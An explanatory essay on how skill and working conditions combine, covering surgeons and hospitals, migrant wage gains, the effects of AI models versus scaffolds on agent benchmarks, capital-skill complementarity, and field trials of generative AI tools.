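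Hospitals matter little for strong surgeons but a great deal for weak ones, which a simple comparison of surgeons and hospitals would have missed. When Mourot left out the pairing term, surgeon groups explained up to six times as much of the variation in survival as hospital groups. That figure alone could suggest that hospitals hardly matter for any surgeon. This is the clearest case here for measuring both inputs and estimating how they combine.

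In these results, better tools improve survival less for strong surgeons, because nearly all of their patients already survive. The constant-elasticity function used earlier can't describe this pattern, because in that function more skill never reduces the extra output from better tools.

The strong surgeons mostly worked at the strong hospitals. Mourot simulated the opposite arrangement, with the weakest surgeons at the best hospitals, and found that deaths within 30 days would fall by 20 percent, or about 800 a year among Medicare patients. Over half of that gain remained when surgeons could move only within their own region. Assigning surgeons at random would reduce deaths by 6 percent.

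These numbers are probably too optimistic. The simulation assumes that surgeons who move will perform the same as their group now does at the new hospital. If Huckman and Pisano are right about familiarity, many would do worse at first. A later abstract of *Should Top Surgeons Practice at Top Hospitals?* on Mourot's website still reports the finding about weaker surgeons but omits the 20 percent figure.

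### The answer depends on the scale

In the example of complications, the better hospital saved more of the weak surgeon's patients, but it cut both surgeons' death rates by the same two thirds. Whether a good hospital helps weak surgeons more can thus depend on how we measure the help. The weak surgeon can even gain more by one measure and the strong surgeon by the other. If a better hospital raises survival from 90 to 95 percent for a weak surgeon and from 97 to 99 percent for a strong one, the weak surgeon's survival rate rises by more percentage points, but his death rate falls by half while the strong surgeon's falls by two thirds.

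| Gain from the better hospital | Weak surgeon | Strong surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in survival, percentage points | 5 | 2 |
| Rise in survival, percent | 5.6 | 2.1 |
| Fall in deaths, percent | 50 | 67 |
| Rise in log-odds of survival | 0.75 | 1.12 |

The odds of survival are the number of survivors for each death, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that number. For the weak surgeon the odds rise from 9 to 19, and for the strong one from about 32 to 99. Taking logs of the rates doesn't settle which surgeon gained more, because the weak surgeon gains more on the log of the survival rate and the strong one gains more on the log of the death rate.

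Mourot rejects the idea that a good hospital adds the same number of percentage points for every surgeon, but notes that the results are consistent with a good hospital adding the same amount to every surgeon's log-odds. Surgeon and hospital may therefore not interact on the log-odds scale.

Percentage points are the right scale for deciding where surgeons should work, because one point is one patient in a hundred whoever operates. Log-odds are more useful for finding a simple rule that predicts results for untried pairings of surgeon and hospital. The two analyses are compatible as long as nobody calls surgeons and hospitals "complements" or "substitutes" without saying which scale they mean.

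Some interactions don't depend on the scale. Ann produces more than Ben at the tax firm and less at the programming firm, and this remains true on any scale that keeps larger numbers larger. But if one worker is better at both workplaces, and one workplace is better for both workers, some such scale always removes the interaction. Reversals like Ann and Ben's are therefore much stronger evidence against ranking workers without considering where they work than interactions that a change of scale can remove.

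If the log-odds of survival are the sum of a surgeon's part and a hospital's part, that sum is a joint index that predicts survival well. This gives some support to the one-quantity view, but additivity also gives each surgeon a separate score that is valid at every hospital. Like other joint indexes, the sum alone can't predict the effect of a move, because a weak surgeon at a good hospital and a strong surgeon at a poor one can have the same sum.

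### Migrants who keep their skills and change countries

Output per worker in the poorest countries is about one thirtieth that of the United States. In *Human Capital and Development Accounting*, Hendricks and Schoellman (2017) compared what immigrants earned before and after they moved to the United States to find out how much of this gap is due to the workers and how much to the place. Most of the data came from a survey of people who received green cards in 2003, about 2,000 of whom reported usable wages from both before and after the move.

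They assumed that output per worker is y = z × h, where h is human capital and z covers everything about the country, including its machines, technology and institutions. If employers pay people in proportion to what they produce, a migrant's wage rises only because z rises. The place's share of the gap between two countries is then

log(wage after / wage before) / log(output per worker in the rich country / output per worker in the poor country).

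When immigrants from the poorest countries moved to the United States, their hourly wages, adjusted for prices, rose 3.2-fold, from $2.82 to $8.91. Output per worker differed between the United States and their home countries by a factor of 31.8. The logarithm of 3.2 is 34 percent of the logarithm of 31.8, so place accounts for about a third of the gap and human capital for two thirds. For all countries with less than a quarter of American output per worker, place accounted for 38 percent and human capital for 62 percent. In the version published in 2018, Hendricks and Schoellman round these shares to 40 and 60 percent and report that wages typically rise two to three times.

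Migrants are far from typical of workers in the countries they leave. Before moving, those from the poorest countries earned about six times what Hendricks and Schoellman would expect an average worker there to earn. Comparing each migrant's wages before and after the move keeps this difference from distorting the results, at least if moving would have multiplied everyone's wage by the same amount.

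The split again depends on using logs. If output in the poor country is 1 and we change the place first, output rises to 3.2, so the place accounts for 2.2 of the total rise of 30.8, or 7 percent. If we change human capital first, output rises to 9.9, and changing the place then adds the remaining 21.9, or 71 percent. Logs are convenient because the place's share is 34 percent in either order, but Mill's objection still applies, because there is no fact about how many dollars of American output are due to the place and how many to human capital.

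Moving to the United States does not raise everyone's wages by the same proportion. The factor by which wages rose was about 1.8 times as large for migrants who had never been to high school as for college graduates. Hendricks and Schoellman attribute this to scarcity, since the United States has many graduates and relatively few workers without schooling. Accounting for scarcity puts human capital's share between one half and two thirds.

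Many immigrants also can't use all of their skills. About two thirds of those from poor countries moved to an occupation that pays less in the United States than their old one does there. If a doctor has to drive a taxi for lack of a medical license, the new wage understates how much working in the United States could add to the doctor's output. Correcting for this lowers the share of cross-country income differences attributed to human capital to about half. In *Skilled Labor Productivity and Cross-country Income Differences*, Hendricks and Schoellman later tried several other models and got shares between one half and three quarters.

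In 2007 and 2008 the American government received too many applications for skilled workers' visas and chose among them at random. *The Roots of Global Wage Gaps* (Clemens, 2010) compares the winners and losers at one multinational software firm. The two groups were alike on average and used the same technology in the same teams, but working outside India raised a person's wage sixfold. Clemens concluded that the country of work accounts for about three quarters of the productivity gap in the software industry, assuming that firms compete enough for wages to reflect what people produce.

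The lottery removes the concern that the workers who moved were those with the most to gain, although about 14 percent of the entrants quit and dropped out of the data. The study also covers only one firm and one kind of visa. The technology did not change, so the sixfold rise can't have come from better software tools and must have come from other things about the location, such as nearby colleagues, institutions and infrastructure. A later paper, *Why Do Programmers Earn More in Houston Than Hyderabad?* (Clemens 2013), finds that technology, human capital and the ease of trading software together explain much less than half of the gap in earnings.

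*The Global Value of Cities* (Bhalothia, Engelstad and colleagues, 2025) gives an even higher estimate, using the job histories of 513 million people, mostly from LinkedIn. People who moved abroad gained 93 percent of the difference in average wages between the two cities, while those who moved within a country gained 45 to 73 percent. But the wages were predicted from details such as job title, employer and location, which could exaggerate the effect of place. Bhalothia and colleagues tried to bound this error and checked their method against Italian records of actual pay.

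These estimates conflict less than they seem to. Hendricks and Schoellman compared migrants' gains with the gap between whole countries, which includes the difference between an American office worker and a farmer who never went to school. Clemens compared only programmers, and Bhalothia and colleagues compared only LinkedIn users. When the people in two places are more alike, differences between them can explain less of the gap, so place accounts for a larger share.

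The multiple is more useful than the share to somebody deciding whether to migrate, but it also varies, from roughly two or three for the average migrant from a poor or middle-income country to six for the programmers. Treating worker and place as separate works best when the multiple is the same for everyone. It depends on schooling, occupation and whether the migrant can get a license, so a forecast for a particular person has to account for all three.

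## How AI models perform when their tools and scaffolds change

A developer can run identical copies of a language model in any number of scaffolds at once, while a surgeon can operate at only one hospital at a time. In 2026 several groups used such runs to divide the performance of AI agents into the effects of the model, the scaffold and the pairing of the two, which correspond to the worker, workplace and match effects. The model usually matters most and the pairing least, but their shares depend a lot on which models and scaffolds the researchers compared.

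### Ability minus difficulty

Much of this work uses item response theory, a method for scoring exams such as the SAT. It gives each test taker an ability and each question a difficulty, and assumes that the chance of success, p, depends only on the gap between them:

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty.

The left side is the log-odds of success. An agent whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. One extra unit of ability raises its success rate to 73 percent, and two extra units raise it to 88 percent.

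Researchers studying agents write an agent's ability as the sum of a term for the model, a term for the scaffold and a term for the pairing of the two. If the pairing term is always zero, a good scaffold multiplies every model's odds of success by the same factor, much as a high-paying firm in the wage studies raises everyone's pay by the same percentage. The gain in percentage points can still vary from model to model, as with the surgeons.

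### When a model has only one scaffold

*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) applied this method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An agent solves a problem if its changes to the code pass hidden tests. In 166 public runs, the model accounted for 53 percent of the variance in ability, the scaffold for 38 percent and the pairing of the two for 9 percent. These shares measure differences between agents, not how much of the work the model or scaffold did.

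The split between model and scaffold is hard to trust, because 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold and 39 of the 65 scaffolds ran only one model. Economists have the same trouble with firms that few workers join or leave. Suppose an agent scores 2 units above average, and its model and scaffold appear nowhere else. All 2 units might come from the model, or all from the scaffold. Whatever the truth, the statistical method divides them in the same proportions as the overall variance, with about 1.06 going to the model, 0.76 to the scaffold and 0.18 to the pairing.

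Bulut therefore removed every run whose model had only one scaffold or whose scaffold had only one model, and repeated this until no such runs were left. The remaining 35 runs covered ten models and ten scaffolds. In these runs, the model's share rose to 81 percent, while the scaffold's fell to 14 percent and the pairing's to 5 percent. With so few runs, these shares are imprecise: the plausible range is 54 to 93 percent for the model and 2 to 39 percent for the scaffold.

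Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents do by typing commands into a terminal, has much better data. More than half of its models ran in several scaffolds, and most runs included five attempts at each task. The model accounted for 88 percent there, the scaffold for 8 percent and the pairing of the two for 4 percent, and the ranges were much narrower.

### Do model and scaffold simply add up?

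If the pairing doesn't matter, two numbers, one for the model and one for the scaffold, are enough to predict how any combination performs. Bulut tested this by fitting the data with and without the pairing term and comparing how probable each version made the results. If the term were zero, the test statistic would exceed 3.8 less than one time in twenty. It was 185 in the 35 runs and 228 in all 166, so strict additivity is clearly false.

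However, each run covered 500 tasks, so the test can detect a small departure. Across all the SWE-bench runs, the pairing effect had a standard deviation of 0.54 units, enough to raise an agent's chance of solving a task from 50 to 63 percent. The model effect had a standard deviation of 1.29 units, enough to raise that chance from 50 to 78 percent.

Some pairings of model and scaffold did matter more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53 percent, with a scaffold from the software company EPAM. GPT-4o solved only 26 percent of the problems with that scaffold, compared with 38 or 39 percent with two others. But reversals like Ann and Ben's were uncommon. Bulut found 15 cases in which two models had both run in the same two scaffolds. In only two of them did the better model depend on the scaffold, and both had small gaps.

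The pairing term also includes effects unrelated to how well a model and scaffold fit together, such as those of a newer scaffold version, extra attempts at each task, or luck. Repeated runs with the same model and scaffold names differed by more than the measurement error. Clerical errors can also inflate the term. Bulut dropped two runs whose files wrongly marked all or most tasks as failures. Keeping them would have raised the estimated variance of the pairing from 0.29 to 1.67.

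Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, had proposed the purely additive version in April, after trying eight formulas for combining the two abilities. They scored each formula by how often it gave a successful attempt a higher predicted chance of success than a failed one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding the abilities scored 0.939. Letting sensitivity to scaffolds vary by model, which allows for a pairing effect, did no better.

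Some very different formulas did nearly as well as the additive one, so this result is only weak support for additivity. A formula that used only the lower of the two abilities, as if model and scaffold worked in fixed proportions, scored 0.937. So did one that used only the higher ability, as if either could make up for the other. The test barely separates these two formulas, so it provides little evidence about how skill and tools combine. The formulas probably score so similarly because most of the score comes from knowing which tasks are hard. Bulut found that ranking the tasks within a run by difficulty alone scores 0.92.

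Better evidence comes from Terminal-Bench, whose makers ran many models in their own scaffold, Terminus 2. Ge and colleagues estimated the models' abilities twice, first from all the runs, which covered 38 models in 112 combinations of model and scaffold, and then from the Terminus 2 runs alone. The correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.974. Some of this agreement is automatic, because the full data include the Terminus 2 runs and the average model was run in only two other scaffolds. Ge and colleagues suggest that the small number of scaffolds may explain the high correlation. Bulut left the Terminus 2 runs out of the first set of estimates and still got a correlation of 0.95 for 25 models, so a model's ability seems to carry over from one coding scaffold to another.

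The scaffold's number is less useful, improving predictions slightly on Terminal-Bench and not at all on SWE-bench. Bulut predicted the results of runs left out of the estimates, choosing runs whose model and scaffold had each appeared in other combinations. On SWE-bench, predictions that took the scaffold into account missed the actual success rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points, compared with 7.2 for averaging the same model's other runs. On Terminal-Bench, the errors were 4.1 and 4.9 points.

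### Running every model in every scaffold

Teams that submit runs to a public leaderboard choose their own combinations of model and scaffold, and presumably prefer ones that work well together. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, avoided this selection by running five models in each of five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each, for 8,025 runs in all. Averaged over four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58 percent of the variance in scores, the scaffold for 12 percent, the pairing of the two for 12 percent, and differences between repeated runs for 18 percent. Repeating the runs made it possible to separate the effect of the pairing from chance, which was mostly impossible with Bulut's data.

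How much the scaffold mattered depended on the task. The scaffold and its pairing with the model together accounted for 40 percent of the variance when agents searched for facts in long patient histories. On long data-processing jobs, where agents rarely succeeded, luck alone accounted for 40 percent.

No scaffold was best for every model, although most of the leads were too small to be sure of. The clearest pairing effect was on web browser tasks, such as resolving an insurance denial on several hospital and insurer websites. The model GPT-OSS-120B completed 26 percent of these tasks in the Claude Code scaffold and at most 3 percent in each of the other four, while Qwen3.6 completed 32 to 47 percent across all five. Wang and colleagues analyzed raw scores rather than log-odds, so some of the 12 percent for pairings may come from the choice of scale.

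The scaffolds differed mainly in how often the model delivered an answer, so a capable model can score poorly in a scaffold that lets its runs time out. On medical calculations and searches of patient histories, the share of runs that ended with a usable answer differed by up to 54 percentage points between scaffolds. On questions that agents answered in every scaffold, average scores usually differed by 2 to 6 points.

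Wang and colleagues also built a scaffold whose features they could switch off one at a time. When they removed the feature that summarizes earlier steps, both GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.6 failed at nearly all the browser tasks, because the history grew too long for the model to read. When they removed the written plan instead, GPT-OSS-120B stopped much sooner and its success rate fell from 18 percent to about zero, but Qwen3.6 did as well as before. Comparisons of whole scaffolds mix the effect of the summaries, which helped both models, with the effect of the plan, which helped only GPT-OSS-120B.

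*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) found that the scaffold hardly mattered in scientific work. The study ran three models in two scaffolds more than 25,000 times, on tasks from eight fields. It attributes 41.4 percent of the explained variance to the model, 30.1 percent to differences between the tasks and 1.5 percent to the scaffold. The model's share is based on a measure of reasoning ability obtained from separate questions in each field, so it also reflects any differences in how well the same model reasons from one field to another.

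The 1.5 percent is low partly because the two scaffolds were so similar. They prompted the model and passed on its tool requests differently, but gave it the same tools. Ríos-García and colleagues also tried a much stronger kind of help by giving an agent the first steps of an earlier successful run. On machine-learning tasks, one or two steps were enough to improve results. When the agent had to identify an unknown molecule or the ions in a solution, it improved only after receiving nearly all the steps.

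### Why the shares differ between studies

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, found a much larger role for scaffolds. They analyzed 54 models and 13 scaffolds on nine benchmarks, and separated effects that hold across benchmarks from those specific to one. The standard deviations of the general effects were 0.78 units for models, 0.79 for scaffolds and 0.36 for pairings of the two. Adding the benchmark-specific effects gives the shares in the last row of this table.

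| | Model | Scaffold | Pairing | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulut, SWE-bench, all runs | 53% | 38% | 9% | in pairing |
| Bulut, SWE-bench, 35 overlapping runs | 81% | 14% | 5% | in pairing |
| Bulut, Terminal-Bench | 88% | 8% | 4% | in pairing |
| Wang and colleagues, medical tasks | 58% | 12% | 12% | 18% |
| Hardy and colleagues, typical single benchmark | 36% | 46% | 18% | not separated |

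The last row is very uncertain because most of these benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds. The general scaffold effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 1.74 units.

The shares also depend on how much the models and scaffolds vary. On Terminal-Bench, the standard deviation was 1.55 units between models and 0.47 between scaffolds. In Hardy and colleagues' data, it was about 0.94 between models and 1.05 between scaffolds on a single benchmark, although the two analyses are not exactly comparable. Large differences between scaffolds are likely in Hardy and colleagues' data because their benchmarks usually pair a general-purpose scaffold with one designed for that test. If a benchmark included only models of nearly equal ability, almost any difference between scaffolds would look important.

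This matters for ranking models. Hardy and colleagues calculated how well a ranking would hold up if evaluators repeated the test with similar tasks and scaffolds, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of complete agents scored between 0.935 and 0.994 on the nine benchmarks, but rankings of the underlying models scored between 0.148 and 0.841. More tasks can't raise the reliability of a model ranking on one benchmark above

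model variance / (model variance + pairing variance / number of scaffolds).

If the pairing variance is half the model variance, reliability is limited to 0.67 with one scaffold and 0.89 with four. In Hardy and colleagues' data, an unlimited number of tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.10. A pairing effect that is small compared with the difference between an old model and a new one can still change the ranking of two models that perform similarly.

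Hardy and colleagues also found that changing the scaffold can alter which tasks a model solves without improving its overall score. Bulut and Ge and colleagues give each agent one ability for all tasks in a benchmark, which assumes that the trade-off between model and scaffold is the same in every task. Hardy and colleagues' finding suggests that this assumption is only roughly true, even within one benchmark.

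### The same model at 70 and 100 percent

Averages can hide very large effects. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games in which an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100 percent, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). Faisal (2026) points out in *ARC Prize 2026* that it needed a special setup adapted to OpenAI's models to do so. On the standard setup it scored 70.3 percent, according to the benchmark's makers, as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

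ARC Prize, which makes the benchmark, described the two setups in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* when it tested that earlier version in September. The standard setup lets a model carry forward the notes it selects. The adapted setup in effect gives the model a better memory, by preserving its internal reasoning from one request to the next and compressing long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
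|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning raised the score a lot in the standard setup but made almost no difference in the adapted one, where there was little left to gain. The adapted setup's better memory also cut the cost of the test at maximum effort from about $26,000 to $17,000.

The best score in the standard setup rose from 62.7 percent with GPT-6 Astra to 70.3 percent with GPT-6.2 Astra, but in the adapted setup it rose only from 99.9 to 100 percent. Someone who saw only the adapted scores would think the model had barely improved. Item response theory can't measure how much the adapted setup helps unless the games are harder, because a score of 100 percent has infinite log-odds.

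OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presented 99.9 percent as the model's own score. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credited the scaffold. Mill would have rejected both claims, since the score required both the model and the scaffold. The test does show that the adapted setup raised this model's best score by about 37 points.

The same setup might add much less to another model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and compressing conversations tripled the score of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but that model had started from a low score. Evaluators would have to test other companies' models with equivalent memory to learn whether better memory helps models in general or suits OpenAI's models especially well. Ge and colleagues warn that pairing effects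 may grow as developers train more models together with specialized scaffolds. A standard setup that discards earlier reasoning puts a model that has learned to rely on it at a disadvantage.

### Affordances that benchmarks hold fixed

The small pairing effects on coding benchmarks are good evidence for scoring models and scaffolds separately and combining the scores with a simple function. An evaluator who has tested a model in some scaffolds, and another scaffold with some other models, can predict the model's score in that scaffold to within about 4 to 7 percentage points. Such predictions would fail if the models' abilities didn't carry over between scaffolds.

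But this evidence covers only a narrow range of tools, since most coding scaffolds let a model read files, edit them and run commands. Over a narrow range, skill and tools look nearly independent even if they are strong complements. At an elasticity of 0.5, raising tools from 1 to 1.1 increases the novice's output by 4.8 percent and the expert's by 7.8 percent, a difference an evaluator could easily miss. Raising tools from 1 to 4 increases the novice's output by 60 percent and the expert's by 150 percent.

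RAG ranks lowest by a wide margin among the 72 scaffolds in Ge and colleagues' ranking. It gives a model far less to work with than the others do, because it finds relevant files and has the model write its solution without exploring the project. Its estimated ability is −2.95, while the next lowest is −1.13. A scaffold effect of −2.95 would lower a model's chance of success on a task from 50 percent to 5 percent.

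These benchmarks provide even less evidence about money, credentials or physical equipment, because they don't compare agents that have these things with agents that lack them. Suppose a task is to pay a supplier from a company's bank account. Every model fails without the password, but with it a strong model succeeds 80 percent of the time and a weak one 10 percent, so the password raises the strong model's success rate by eight times as much. If every agent in a study had the password, the whole difference would appear to come from the models, and if none had it, there would be no difference. To estimate what the password adds, evaluators have to run both models with and without it, using a simulated bank if a real one would be too dangerous.

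## Whether tools help the skilled or the unskilled more

Whether a resource helps the skilled or the unskilled more depends on the resource. A bank password helps a strong AI model more than a weak one, but a good hospital helps weak surgeons more than strong ones. In 1969 the economist Zvi Griliches proposed that machines replace unskilled workers more easily than skilled ones, and looked for evidence in regions whose workforces differed in skill. If this "capital-skill complementarity" holds, cheaper machines raise demand for skilled workers relative to unskilled ones and widen the pay gap between them. Many recent studies of human workers using generative AI (programs that write text or code) as a tool have found the opposite pattern, with the least skilled gaining most.

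### Machines and educated workers

The skill premium is the wage of skilled workers relative to unskilled ones. It has risen a lot in the United States since 1980, even though skilled workers became more plentiful, which by itself should have lowered it. Krusell, Ohanian and colleagues (2000), in *Capital-skill Complementarity and Inequality*, explained the rise with a production function that has two stages. Equipment K and skilled labor S first form a composite,

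X = [λK^r + (1 − λ)S^r]^(1/r),

which then combines with unskilled labor U:

output = [μU^q + (1 − μ)X^q]^(1/q).

The weights are λ and μ, and buildings enter through a separate term. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − r) in the first stage and 1/(1 − q) in the second. Krusell and colleagues used American data for 1963 to 1992 to estimate an elasticity of 0.67 between equipment and skilled labor and 1.67 between equipment and unskilled labor. In their model, with these estimates, changes in the amounts of equipment and labor accounted for most of the variation in the skill premium over that period.

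Suppose we ignore buildings, start with one unit of each input, and set both weights to one half. Quadrupling the equipment then doubles the skilled wage and raises the unskilled wage by 20 percent, so the skill premium rises by 68 percent. Equipment therefore complements both kinds of labor in the weaker sense, but only skilled labor in the stronger sense.

Under this function, skilled and unskilled labor also can't be combined into a single number. If one skilled hour could replace two unskilled hours before the equipment quadrupled, it can replace about 3.4 afterward. Leontief's condition fails because the trade-off between the two kinds of labor depends on the machines they work with.

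*Revisiting Capital-Skill Complementarity, Inequality, and Labor Share* (Ohanian, Orak and Shen, 2021) extended the data to 2019, when the stock of equipment was more than eighty times its 1963 level. The old estimates still predicted the skill premium well until the mid-2010s. But they also implied that workers' share of national income would rise from an average of 69 percent to about 78 percent, when it actually fell.

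With the newer data, the elasticity between equipment and skilled labor rose to 0.76, and that between equipment and unskilled labor was 1.76. With these values, the skill premium in the example above would rise by 58 percent instead of 68. Ohanian and colleagues suggest that equipment may have become less complementary to skill because technologies such as AI now replace some skilled work. The evidence for this is weak, because the estimate changed mainly to fit the fall in workers' share of income, which has many other possible causes.

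### Why one country's history is not enough

Peter Diamond, Daniel McFadden and Miguel Rodriguez showed in a 1978 chapter that smooth data on one economy over time can't separate the elasticity of substitution from the bias of technical change, which is the extent to which progress makes one input more effective relative to another. Grossman and Oberfield (2022), in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, compare the problem to estimating a demand curve from prices and quantities when supply and demand may both have shifted.

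Suppose that over thirty years the amount of tools per skilled worker quadruples, and the total pay of skilled workers doubles relative to what the tools earn for their owners. An elasticity of substitution of two thirds would explain this if neither input became more effective. An elasticity of 0.5 would also explain it if skilled workers became twice as effective relative to the tools, as would an elasticity of 2 if they became sixteen times as effective. Economists can't distinguish these cases from the quantities and payments alone, because they can't observe effectiveness.

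Krusell and colleagues got a definite answer by assuming that the effectiveness of skilled and unskilled labor had no trend. If graduates became more productive for reasons unrelated to equipment, such as better management, they would wrongly attribute the gain to equipment. Leon-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2010), in *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change*, are more optimistic. By estimating the production function together with firms' choices of inputs, they could recover both the elasticity and the bias from simulated data under some conditions. But Grossman and Oberfield point out that nobody can test an assumption about the bias without already knowing the elasticity.

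A better solution is to use changes in equipment prices that are unrelated to anyone's productivity. In *Capital-skill complementarity in firms and in the aggregate economy*, Berlingieri, Boeri and colleagues (2024) used the cost of transport to France. When jet fuel becomes more expensive, equipment prices rise more for a firm that flies its machines in from far away than for one that buys them nearby. Berlingieri and colleagues estimated how French firms changed their use of skilled and unskilled labor in response.

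They then calculated the effect on the whole economy, which can differ from the effect within firms. Cheaper equipment lets firms that use a lot of it cut their prices and win customers. If those firms also employ many skilled workers, demand for skilled workers rises even if no firm changes its own mix of labor.

Berlingieri and colleagues found that equipment complements skill, but only about a tenth as strongly as in Krusell and colleagues' work. A 1 percent fall in the price of equipment raised the French skill premium by 0.06 percent, so halving the price would raise it by roughly 4 percent. Krusell and colleagues' method gives similar results for France and the United States, so the choice of country doesn't explain the difference. Between 1997 and 2007, cheaper equipment was not enough to offset the growing supply of skilled workers, and Berlingieri and colleagues attribute the remaining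 rise in demand for them to technical change unrelated to equipment. Their estimate deserves more weight than the older ones because it allows for such change.

Other studies also find that tools help skilled workers more. Taniguchi and Yamada (2022), in *The Race between Technology and Woman*, found in data from 11 rich countries that computing and communications equipment complemented skilled labor more than unskilled labor, and women's labor more than men's. The pattern is older than computers. *The Origins of Technology-Skill Complementarity* (1998) infers that this complementarity was as large in American manufacturing from 1909 to 1919 as in recent decades.

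Models and scaffolds have improved together, so the identification problem would also affect anyone who tried to work out how much scaffolds have contributed to the rising scores of AI agents.

### Trials of generative AI

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a company that gave its customer support agents an AI assistant, which suggested replies during chats. The company introduced it gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who didn't yet. Their 2023 paper reports that the assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 14 percent on average and by 34 percent for novices and less skilled agents. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review of research on generative AI, notes that the study covered 5,179 agents and found that the assistant didn't significantly help the most skilled or experienced.

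As with the surgeons, the constant-elasticity function can't produce this result at any elasticity. Among support agents, the result probably arose because the assistant spread the best agents' methods. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that less skilled agents began to write more like highly skilled ones. In effect, the tool gave them some of the skill that the experts already had. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found signs that AI can even disrupt the work of top performers.

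Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang found a similar pattern in writing, where ChatGPT narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger writers. They gave 453 college-educated professionals short writing tasks from their own occupations, such as press releases and reports, and let a randomly chosen half use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40 percent less time, and graders rated their work 18 percent higher.

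A trial in Kenya had the opposite result. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave a random selection of 640 small-business owners an AI adviser they could consult by text message. On average it had no detectable effect on their businesses. But owners who had been doing well before the trial did about 15 percent better with the adviser, while those who had been doing badly did about 8 percent worse.

Experienced programmers have also had mixed results. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each task. They took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. They had expected AI to cut their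 time by 24 percent, and afterward they still believed it had saved them 20 percent.

The slowdown was larger on tasks the developers knew better, which fits the idea that AI helps experts less. But the trial had no novices, so it can't show that they would have gained. Becker and colleagues warn that they had too little data to be confident about such subgroups. The AI's unreliability was probably another cause of the slowdown, since the developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) found that 96 Google engineers took about 21 percent less time with AI on a complex task, although the margin of error was large. Engineers who spent more hours a day on code were faster with AI, so practice doesn't always reduce the benefit.

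The METR result also comes from a trial of early-2025 AI tools. METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers from the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new recruits took 4 percent less, with a range from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

METR regards even these figures as unreliable and probably too low. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had left some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part. The second trial is therefore weak evidence about the size of the benefit, and even weaker evidence about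 whether experts gain less.

These trials don't directly contradict capital-skill complementarity, because they compare people who already do the same job, while Krusell and colleagues compared more and less educated workers across a whole economy. An AI assistant could narrow the gap between good and bad support agents but widen the gap between agents and engineers by reducing the number of agents a company needs.

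### Bicycles for the mind

*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) uses a model of tools for thinking, such as computers, to explain why some help the less skilled and others the more skilled. It divides a worker's ability into three parts. Implementation skill is the ability to carry out a step, such as doing a calculation. Opportunity judgment is the ability to notice something worth improving. Payoff judgment is knowing what to do with a result, as when a doctor chooses a treatment after a diagnosis.

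The work proceeds in rounds. In each round the worker spots an opportunity with probability g, and the job ends the first time she doesn't. On average, she works on g/(1 − g) opportunities, which is 1 if g is 0.5 and 1.5 if g is 0.6. For each opportunity she chooses how much effort to make. Her attempt succeeds with a probability p that rises with her effort, her skill and the quality of her tool, and she realizes the value of a success with probability j, which is her payoff judgment. In the simplest version,

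total value = g/(1 − g) × (p × j × value of a success − cost of effort).

Agrawal and colleagues define a cognitive tool as something that raises the chance of success or lowers the cost of effort, and makes extra effort less worthwhile. A worker who gets one therefore puts in less effort but ends up better off.

In their worked example, p is the square root of (skill × effort + tool). Suppose each unit of effort costs 1, a success is worth 2, and the worker always realizes that value. The table shows the total value four workers produce, minus the cost of their effort.

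| | No tool | Modest tool (0.25) | Strong tool (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill 0.5, g = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Skill 1, g = 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 2 |
| Skill 0.5, g = 0.6 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Skill 1, g = 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.88 | 3 |

In the first two rows, the modest tool adds 0.5 for the less skilled worker and 0.25 for the more skilled one. It does the same amount of work for both, but the less skilled worker would have needed twice as much effort as the more skilled one to do that work herself. The strong tool does all the work, so skill no longer matters. Tools and implementation skill are therefore substitutes, as in the study of customer support.

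Opportunity judgment has the opposite effect. Of two workers with skill 1, the better judge of opportunities produces 0.5 more value without a tool and 1 more with the strong one. A tool that makes each improvement more valuable is worth more to someone who finds more of them. This is why Agrawal and colleagues conclude that opportunity judgment always complements cognitive tools. But it does so only in the weaker sense. Because g multiplies everything else, the strong tool doubles the value each worker produces, and the ratio between them stays the same.

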